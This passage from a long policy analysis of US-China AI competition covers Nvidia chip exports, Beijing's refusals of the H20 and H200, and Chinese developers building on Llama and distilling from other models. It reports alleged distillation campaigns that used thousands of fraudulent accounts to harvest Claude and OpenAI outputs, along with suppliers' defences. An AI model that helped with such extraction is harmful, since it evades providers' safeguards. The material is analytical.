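On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Lutnick's remark about addicted developers, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. In August officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and the Financial Times reported that some senior leaders had found Lutnick's words insulting. In September the regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer Nvidia chip that complied with American rules. By November Beijing had told data centres that received state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

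The remark probably affected the timing of this campaign more than its direction. According to Rhodium Group, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had already issued energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations, though it had not enforced them. The rules gave Beijing a way to push out the H20 whenever domestic supply allowed.

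Beijing may instead have refused the H20 to get a better chip. Under the sliding scale, refusing a chip is one way to signal that domestic ones have improved. Washington offered the far stronger H200 within five months, which fits this explanation. But Beijing then held back the H200 as well, which it had little reason to do if it only wanted a better chip.

### The H200 and the Hong Kong stockpile

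In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the value of each sale. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, the chip offered earlier. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia, and Washington collected its 25% as an import tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China. They probably took this route because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. About ten Chinese firms received approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

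Few of the H200s reached mainland China, where the National Development and Reform Commission insisted on approving each purchase separately. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each that summer. American licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*), but Beijing wanted companies to keep most of them in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

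In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should put Chinese processors first for inference. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, so Beijing was allowing foreign chips where it had no good substitute and steering the easier work to domestic suppliers, who gain experience from every sale.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The week before, Huang, the industry's best-known advocate of the dependence strategy, had resigned as Nvidia's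 chief executive after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips would be enough to explain the halt. The new rule is not an obvious cause, since it covers data centres in third countries, not licensed sales to Chinese buyers. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong were probably still unsold.

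### What the market-share figures measure

Huang often said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. IDC, a market research firm, put the share at 34% in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28%. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about 40% each for Nvidia and Huawei in 2025 and forecast 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

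| Nvidia's share | Source | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | Huang | Before the controls | Nvidia's own estimate, basis not stated |
| 0% | Huang | From late 2025 | Probably Nvidia's sales of advanced chips |
| About 40% | Bernstein | 2025 | China's AI chip market |
| About 8% | Bernstein | 2026 (forecast) | China's AI chip market |
| 34% | IDC | January to June 2026 | Data-centre AI chips shipped |

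IDC's percentages are shares of the number of chips shipped, regardless of price or computing power. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips and Huawei 572,000 in six months, which implies a total market of about two million. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei's had risen from a little over 300,000.

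Huang's figure of zero makes sense if it covers only Nvidia's own sales of advanced chips. He was already using it in October 2025, when H20 sales had almost stopped, and the H200 had hardly begun to ship in the first half of 2026. Few of the 678,000 chips IDC counted can therefore have been H200s, and it is unclear what the rest were. They may include weaker cards that need no licence, older stock, or restricted chips that reached China through intermediaries. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify the products or say whether it counted the B200 and B300, which Washington has never licensed for China.

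Whether Huawei or Nvidia supplied more raw processing power depends on the mix of chips. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs and all of Nvidia's were as weak as the H20, Huawei supplied more than four times as much as Nvidia. If Nvidia's were instead all as strong as the H200, Nvidia supplied over 50% more than Huawei.

Nvidia lost most of its position as a general supplier of AI chips in China but kept much of its position in training. Its share fell from nearly the whole market to a third, while Chinese suppliers together passed half, according to Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. After almost four years of American controls and a year of Chinese discouragement, Nvidia was still the largest single supplier by number of chips, and its chips still did the most demanding work.

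### Generators and their owners

CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) compares AI chips to generators. A utility company controls the supply and price of electricity every day, but a generator's maker has no say over what the owner powers with it, and the owner can replace it or run it alongside a local one. A Chinese company can likewise use Nvidia chips today, run its own software on them, and add Huawei chips as they improve.

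CNAS expects Chinese laboratories to manage the move away from Nvidia chips because American laboratories have done so without the political pressure that Chinese ones face. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips and then moved most of its computing to Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips, though it still uses some from Nvidia. Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

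The American cases are good evidence that engineers can work without CUDA, but weak evidence of how difficult that is in China. TSMC makes the TPU and Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, so the American laboratories gave up familiar software but kept advanced manufacturing. American rules bar Huawei from TSMC, so a Chinese laboratory that leaves Nvidia also has to accept a weaker chip. In the hypothetical training run, Anthropic would have faced something like the 17 days that software accounts for, while a Chinese developer would face all 27.

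Those who think China depends on Nvidia point out that its companies buy Nvidia chips when they can. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial mainland market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed orders worth over $35 billion at list price for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reported that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of those orders. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

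Such demand is weak evidence of dependence on Nvidia when AI chips are scarce, and an analyst quoted by ABC News said that demand in China still exceeded supply. Buyers may want Nvidia in particular because their software and their staff's skills are built around its chips, or they may want any chip they can get because Chinese companies need more computing power than all suppliers together can provide. The tripled price fits both explanations. The RTX orders are also a poor measure of real need, since customers who expect rationing often ask for more than they want in the hope of receiving a larger share.

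### Uptake, lock-in and deterrence

Chinese companies bought the A800, the H800 and the H20 while they could, and they kept seeking Nvidia chips after their own government told them to stop. As the theory of dependence predicts, each company considered its own costs and ignored the leverage its purchases gave Washington. The Chinese state cared a great deal about that leverage, and its control over customs approvals was enough to overrule the companies. The strategy's advocates had assumed that a good enough product would secure sales, but this was wrong for the H200.

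Lock-in to Nvidia held in frontier training, where companies went through intermediaries and paid steep prices to keep using its chips, but it was much weaker in inference. IDC counted 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators in the first half of 2026, mostly from Chinese manufacturers, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). These chips made up about half of the market and cannot run CUDA programs directly, so Chinese buyers had to move a large amount of work away from CUDA within a few years. Some switched because they had no alternative, so the shift shows that switching was feasible but not that it was inexpensive.

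The evidence for deterrence is the weakest of the three. Huawei nearly doubled its shipments in a year, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased theirs. The state chip fund raised its largest sum in 2024, while the H20 was legally on sale. Huawei's sales were limited by how many chips it could make, so imports did not reduce them as hoped. According to Rhodium Group, even the higher estimates of Huawei's 2025 output depended partly on chip components that TSMC had made for Sophgo and PowerAir, two obscure Chinese firms that Huawei used as proxies. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, and Huawei's increase covered only about half of that gap.

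Washington also kept its controls on chipmaking equipment while it allowed chip sales. Rhodium Group expected Nvidia to want this, since better equipment would help Huawei compete. The trial therefore tested dependence on chips and denial of equipment together, and the equipment controls explain Huawei's shortages better than H20 sales do. These figures are too crude to show whether the H20 had any deterrent effect of its own.

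Defenders of the strategy can fairly argue that it never had a proper trial. After October 2022, Chinese companies could see that any sale might be followed by another cutoff, so they had a reason to support Huawei as insurance. Rhodium Group itself thought that keeping China dependent was arguably viable before that date. The earlier record partly supports this argument. When Nvidia had nearly the whole market, few Chinese AI companies had any reason to buy a domestic chip, and domestic suppliers missed the experience they would have gained from large sales. Yet Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before Washington blacklisted it and while Nvidia chips were freely available. Open supply reduced demand for Chinese chips but did not stop the state or Huawei from pursuing them.

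### From chips to models

Beijing's response is the part of this record that applies best to AI models. Chinese officials held up chips that their own companies wanted, and they would have more reason to refuse a hosted model because its supplier keeps more control over it. Chinese models are also closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are, so China would lose less by refusing a foreign model than it did by refusing the H200.

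The findings on lock-in apply less well to AI models. Companies stay with Nvidia because of its software and because the best alternative is a weaker chip in short supply. Both obstacles are smaller for a company changing its AI model.

Exporting chips did little to discourage Chinese competitors, but exporting models could do more. Chinese developers use imported chips to build their own models, so selling chips helps the developers that a dependence strategy for models would try to discourage. An imported model competes with those developers directly. Because chips were scarce, Chinese companies bought imported chips on top of Huawei's rather than in place of them, but a hosted model can take on new customers as long as its provider has servers, and each one may be a customer that a Chinese developer loses. CNAS recommends renting out computing power and exporting models and applications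 instead of selling chips. For this strategy to work, Beijing would first have to let Chinese companies use the American models.

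## Does access to a model help the rival's own developers?

A chip's owner learns very little about making chips by running programs on one, but a model's users can use it to help build another model. Developers can retrain an open-weight model or copy its design, and they can train their own model on a hosted model's answers. These practices lower the cost of building a domestic model. In the break-even example, a lower cost was enough to make a country build its own even when it had little reason to distrust its supplier.

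### Chinese models built on Llama

Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and copies were circulating online within about a week. In July it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Llama was the best American language model that Chinese engineers could study and modify. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama.

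Some Chinese developers only adapted Llama. Meta had trained the model mostly on English, and its vocabulary covered just a few hundred Chinese characters. Yiming Cui and other Chinese researchers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens, trained the model further on Chinese text and published the result. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a small Llama model for intelligence work.

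Other developers took Llama's design and trained their own weights. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the former head of Google China, Kai-Fu Lee, released a model in November 2023 that had Llama's structure with a few parts renamed. After an outside engineer noticed, the company restored the names and said it had trained the model from scratch. DeepSeek's first general language model, released the same month, also followed Llama's design closely. A model with Llama's structure could run on the free software that programmers had written for Llama. Newcomers also learned from Meta's papers how much data to use and which design choices worked, which saved them many failed experiments.

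Llama soon held the best Chinese teams back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that Llama's structure was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted to build applications quickly, but was already well behind the best foreign designs in efficiency. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released that December, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Five months earlier, Meta had reported 30.8 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips with faster links between them. V3 matched or beat that model on most published tests.

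Nobody has counted the Chinese firms that would have trained their own models without Llama, so its effect on Chinese investment is unknown. Chinese organisations had released more than a hundred language models by the second half of 2023. Some of these were Llama with extra training, so a number of firms probably saved money that they would otherwise have spent on research. But the companies with enough money and staff to train large models kept training them. By December 2025 more than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing strong open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five of them that ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers.

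Free models did lead one well-funded Chinese developer to give up. In early 2025 01.AI stopped training its largest models and began to build its products on DeepSeek's. Advocates of the dependence strategy hope for this kind of deterrence, but the free models in this case were Chinese. Llama mostly lowered the cost of entry, much like the core technology in Choi's model.

### Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as foundations

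Within two years Chinese developers were building mainly on each other. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama. Kimi K2, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a structure similar to DeepSeek V3's. Entering the field also kept getting easier. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in November 2025 that some Chinese laboratories with top scores had "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek" (quoted in Willison 2025). Many needed only about six months to come close to the best open-weight models.

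Foreign developers have built on Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Chinese models in September 2025. Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and did a large amount of further training itself, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Model Provenance And Attribution Dispute* (2026). Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, trained its Inkling model independently but used text generated by Kimi K2.5 early in the fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that the laboratory could legally learn from a Chinese model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid similar use of their models.

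A country that publishes model weights therefore helps its competitors. Meta's published weights helped Chinese developers, and Chinese developers' published weights now help American start-ups. Recipients can use the weights at little cost and without becoming dependent on the publisher.

### What one model can learn from another

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the full set of probabilities that a larger model assigned to every possible answer, as three Google researchers did in 2015. Companies that sell access to hosted models do not normally reveal those probabilities, so outsiders train on the text of the answers, which Lambert describes as a form of synthetic data (Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). Every large developer does this with its own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

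DeepSeek's six small models are a well-documented example. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 samples of R1's worked solutions to problems until they could write similar solutions themselves. The written reasoning matters more than the final answers, since a model trained only on answers learns little about how to reach them.

Text from a stronger model is most useful to a rival's developers for fine-tuning, the second of three stages in training a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, often about a million of them. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Text from a stronger model can't contribute much to this stage, because the model being trained has to learn from its own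 attempts, and generating those attempts uses most of the computing power.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert calls fine-tuning on another model's answers the start of a long process. He thinks it helps most when a developer has no good examples in a new subject, such as advanced physics problems. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the teams behind the leading open training recipes have struggled to switch to stronger teachers.

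### The accusations

In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it repeated the charge of distillation in a memo to Congress in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed numbers. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said it had identified the three companies from technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

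In June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the company alleged that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day.

Lambert estimated the amount of text in the February campaigns by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies the same assumption to each company and compares the result with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3, the open model Lambert helped build.

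| Accused company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Implied tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | about a tenth to a fifth |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 2 to 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 7 to 16 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | 14 to 36 times |

DeepSeek's alleged use was too small to have mattered much. Lambert thought the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training, though he didn't consider it crucial. The token counts overstate the number of useful examples, since an AI agent may send the model dozens of requests for one programming task, and developers usually discard much of what they collect.

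Estimates of how much distillation explains Chinese progress depend partly on who makes them. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, argued that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepted that distilled data helps a model begin to reason but denied that it was the main driver of Chinese progress. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions against laboratories that commit fraud, reached a similar view in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). He expected that ending the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese developers but not stop them, and he attributed R1's gains mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. Lambert isn't neutral either, since he builds open models and has relied on synthetic data himself, but Fedasiuk had no such reason to play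 distillation down.

Kevin Xu, an investor who visited several Chinese laboratories, thinks the main motive for distillation is a shortage of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* explains his view that independent start-ups need the shortcut, while laboratories inside large companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. When it was published, Anthropic had not accused any laboratory inside a large company. Anthropic's later letter about Alibaba, if accurate, weakens the distinction, because Alibaba has more such data than almost any company in China.

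### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lambert had previously estimated the gap between American and Chinese models at six to nine months. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he lowered his estimate to perhaps three to five months.

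American officials reacted within days. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on an industrial scale. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a "heist". Forkast reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander". Moonshot attributed K3's abilities to its own innovations.

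Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Lambert also wrote that on this timeline Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Pretraining a model of K3's size takes far longer than two weeks, and the fine-tuning examples have to be ready before the long stretch of reinforcement learning begins.

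The 15-day figure is a little too short. In *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, the blogger ignacyr (2026) counted 37 days from Fable 5's first release in June to Moonshot's launch. But Washington restricted access to the model three days after its release, so Moonshot would have had about 18 days of ordinary access before the launch. That might be enough for a few last corrections, but it is not enough to make Fable 5 an important source.

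But the timing clears Moonshot only of copying Fable 5. Anthropic's February allegation concerned older Claude models, which Moonshot would have had many months to use. According to ignacyr, K3 identified itself as Claude about 15% of the time. Lambert himself attributes such slips to training on Claude's text, though some could come by accident from the text by Claude that is now common on the web. K3 most plausibly learned something from earlier Claude models and almost nothing from Fable 5. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* judged Kratsios's stronger charge technically weak.

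Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that K3 generally beat Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own tests. If K3 was distilled from older American models, it had overtaken some strong models from the same families by the time it came out. Lambert gives a similar example of a mid-sized Claude model that for a time outperformed the larger one it was distilled from. But this usually takes good data and a great deal of further training, and Moonshot had to supply both.

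On 30 September, OpenAI added an accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Because the campaign began only about two weeks before K3's launch, it is more likely to have helped later models than K3.

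### Talent, money and scarce chips

Lambert changed his mind about the efficiency of Chinese laboratories during 2026. In February he said it was misleading to argue that they were substantially more efficient than Western ones. In July, after K3, he wrote that they were far more efficient with capital, having raised orders of magnitude less money than their American counterparts. He could not say exactly why, but mentioned lower pay and better execution as possible explanations.

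Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Lower pay lets Chinese laboratories hire skilled people cheaply, but it also contributes to their losing many others to the United States, where most of those who move stay.

Reproducing an innovation also costs less than discovering it. Epoch AI notes that companies with the most computing power developed many of the field's main innovations, including the modern large language model and reasoning models. Laboratories with less can skip the failed experiments and reproduce what worked, often from published papers, without access to the foreign product. Kimi Delta Attention, a new component of K3, is an example. Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so long documents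 require a great deal of computation. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a running summary that the model updates as it reads. It resembles a design that researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in late 2024, and by mid-2026 Moonshot had put its own version into a frontier model.

The other well-known way to save computation is the mixture of experts, in which a model contains many small sub-networks and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts in each such layer and uses 16 at a time, or less than 2%, so it can store as much as a very large model while using a fraction of the computation to run. Moonshot credits K3's new structure and better training data and methods with a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2.

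The chip shortage may explain only part of these savings. Meinhardt and colleagues think that it pushed Chinese developers towards them, and the clearest case is DeepSeek V3, whose engineers wrote special low-level code to work around the slowed links of Nvidia's H800 chips. But every developer gains from more efficient training, and the French company Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The shortage was also only partial. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for K3, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. Chinese laboratories have also served fewer customers than American ones, which leaves more of their chips free for training. But when demand for K3 surged, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers.

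### A small lead that teaches

These causes overlap too much for anyone to say what percentage is due to distillation. But we can still work out how even a modest contribution from it would affect the release-just-ahead rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese one, and that American companies sell China a model that is 4 months ahead. Chinese developers would need 4 months to match that model without access to it. If access saves them one month, they match it in 3, and the American companies have to release a new version that is again 4 months ahead. Chinese developers then make 16 months' worth of progress in a year, while the American frontier advances by 12. After two years the gap has shrunk from 12 months to 4, and the export version is the best model the American companies have. If limits on use reduce the time saved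 to half a month, the gap takes nearly five years to shrink that far.

The real starting position is less favourable than in the example. The whole American lead is three to five months, about as large as the margin there, so an American company could hardly offer China something clearly better without offering its best or nearly its best model. Rivals can also start learning from any new release immediately. Anthropic reported that when it launched a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

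The saving probably shrinks as the rival catches up. A developer close to the frontier learns less from each answer a foreign model gives, and Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Chinese developers can also learn from Chinese open-weight models, which now work well for this and are easier to adapt. In that case, access to American models would do little to speed up or slow down China's progress.

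### Limits on use

Suppliers have three main ways to make a hosted model less useful for training rival models. They can show only a summary of its reasoning, close the accounts of customers whose requests look like attempts to collect training data, and check who customers are before giving them access. Hiding the full reasoning affects ordinary customers the least, since a bank that wants a contract summarised rarely needs to see every step. Anthropic says it is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate customers.

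In February, Lambert doubted that restrictions on distillation could work well, writing that it would be far harder to restrict than chip shipments. By November there was some evidence against him. Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. This was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

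This is the best evidence so far that distillation matters to a leading Chinese developer, because someone close to the company described what happened when distillation became harder. But it is one anonymous account of one delay, which the safeguards only partly caused. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month. Computing power was the larger threat to the schedule, since the new American rule on overseas data centres could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Moonshot likewise expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas chips. No one has reported a comparable estimate for losing access to American models alone.

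The law adds little to these technical limits. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, and several of the experts Shen quoted argued that a model's output has no copyright. A ban on distillation in the supplier's contract would be as hard to enforce in China as a grant-back clause.

All the alleged campaigns took place while the companies concerned had no official access, so they show how Chinese developers behaved under a denial strategy. Under a dependence strategy, they would no longer need false accounts, and the supplier would know its customers' names and could refuse the laboratories. But it would also have to serve millions of ordinary users, and collecting outputs for distillation would be much easier to hide in that traffic than it is now. China's largest potential customers for a hosted model, such as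 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all train their own models. A supplier that refused them would give up much of the market it wanted to make dependent. If it sold to them under limits strict enough to prevent distillation, it would restrict the heavy use that makes a model hard to replace.

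## Two cutoffs of AI models: 2024 and 2026

Twice, large numbers of foreign users have lost access to American AI models. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked traffic from China, where it had never officially sold its models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, and customers in allied countries lost them without warning. These two episodes give some idea of the real value of a fallback and the real risk of a cutoff, for which the break-even example used invented numbers.

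### OpenAI's block in China

ChatGPT had been unavailable in China since its release in November 2022, and in February 2023 Chinese regulators reportedly told companies including Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT services to the public (Lu, *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*). Chinese developers used OpenAI's models anyway, through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to a model. Some hid their location with a virtual private network, others paid resellers to forward their requests from abroad, and a few connected directly from China, though not reliably.

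In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed these developers to say that from 9 July it would block API traffic from places it did not support. Its list of supported places covered 188 countries and regions but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI gave no reason. Lu suggested that it may have worried about hackers and about Chinese companies training models on its outputs, or may have expected American rules on cloud access.

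Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw the block as a sales opportunity. On 25 June, the day many developers heard about it, Microsoft's official WeChat account published a guide to moving OpenAI workloads to Azure, its cloud service, which operates in China with a local partner. Customers applied with a company name or work email. Some said they had used the OpenAI models on Azure to train their own, although Microsoft said its terms forbade this. In July, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that nothing had changed for Azure customers in China, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*.

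According to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*, Azure then became the only compliant way to reach OpenAI's models from the mainland. In October 2024 Microsoft closed this route to individuals but kept it open to business customers. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, attributed the change to local regulatory requirements. The block therefore fell mostly on small developers and start-ups, while the large companies whose dependence would interest a government could continue using the models through Microsoft. A government that wanted to use a cutoff as a threat would have had to restrict both OpenAI and Microsoft.

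### Free tokens and moving services

Chinese developers responded within a day. Alibaba's cloud division offered 22 million free tokens and help with migration, and nearly ten other companies announced discounted migration services (Dou, 2024, *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*). Zhipu AI, now known abroad as Z.ai, offered 150 million tokens, two thirds of them for a smaller model. Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time and called its service "the hometown cloud". Shares in the speech-technology company iFlytek rose 7.8% in a day.

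These offers were small. OpenAI then charged $5 to $15 per million tokens for GPT-4o, its main model, so 22 million tokens would have cost $110 to $330. That many tokens is enough to test a replacement but not to run a business on it. The block was also not the only reason for the offers, since Chinese developers had been in a price war since May.

The companies also made claims about quality that nobody could check. A Chinese technology outlet estimated that domestic models could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, but didn't explain the figure. Zhipu had said in January that its GLM-4 reached 90% of GPT-4's ability. Developers on social media were more skeptical. Lu pointed out that people who put up with VPNs, resellers and unstable connections to reach a foreign model must have thought it considerably better than the local ones.

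Nobody has published a count of how many of OpenAI's Chinese users moved to a domestic model, stayed with OpenAI through Azure, or kept their old workaround. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that Chinese developers with overseas servers noticed no immediate effect. There is also good evidence that earlier restrictions had not worked. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise abstracts polished by ChatGPT, using telltale words such as "delve". They found that scientists in countries where OpenAI barred ChatGPT, including China and Russia, used it more than scientists elsewhere. The gap appeared before China had a major legal model of its own. Use may have been higher in the barred countries because scientists who write English as a second language have more reason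 to want the help, but an effective restriction would have left hardly any use to detect.

Later studies show Chinese users moving towards open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers from 2023 to June 2026 and found that the odds of choosing an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high for papers from Chinese institutions as for other papers. If the rate were 50% for other papers, it would be about 69% for the Chinese papers. These studies don't show that the block caused the shift. Open-weight use rose in every group, and Chinese models were also improving quickly.

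In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted forks, the copies developers make of a shared code repository to work on it, around major American policy events. Weekly forks of language-model repositories associated with China rose by 0.143 per repository, or one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The response was strongest around the chip controls. The estimate pools the events, so it cannot isolate the effect of losing access to OpenAI.

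### Anthropic's rule on ownership

OpenAI had blocked access by location, which left a gap for Chinese companies with offices elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that gap in its own terms of service. It barred any company, wherever it operated, that was more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country Anthropic did not serve, such as China. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the authorities, and that they could use its models to help Chinese developers compete.

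An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annual revenue was then running at about $5 billion, so Chinese-owned customers may have supplied several per cent of it, even though Anthropic did not officially sell in China. Zhipu again offered a migration package, with free tokens and a cheaper coding plan.

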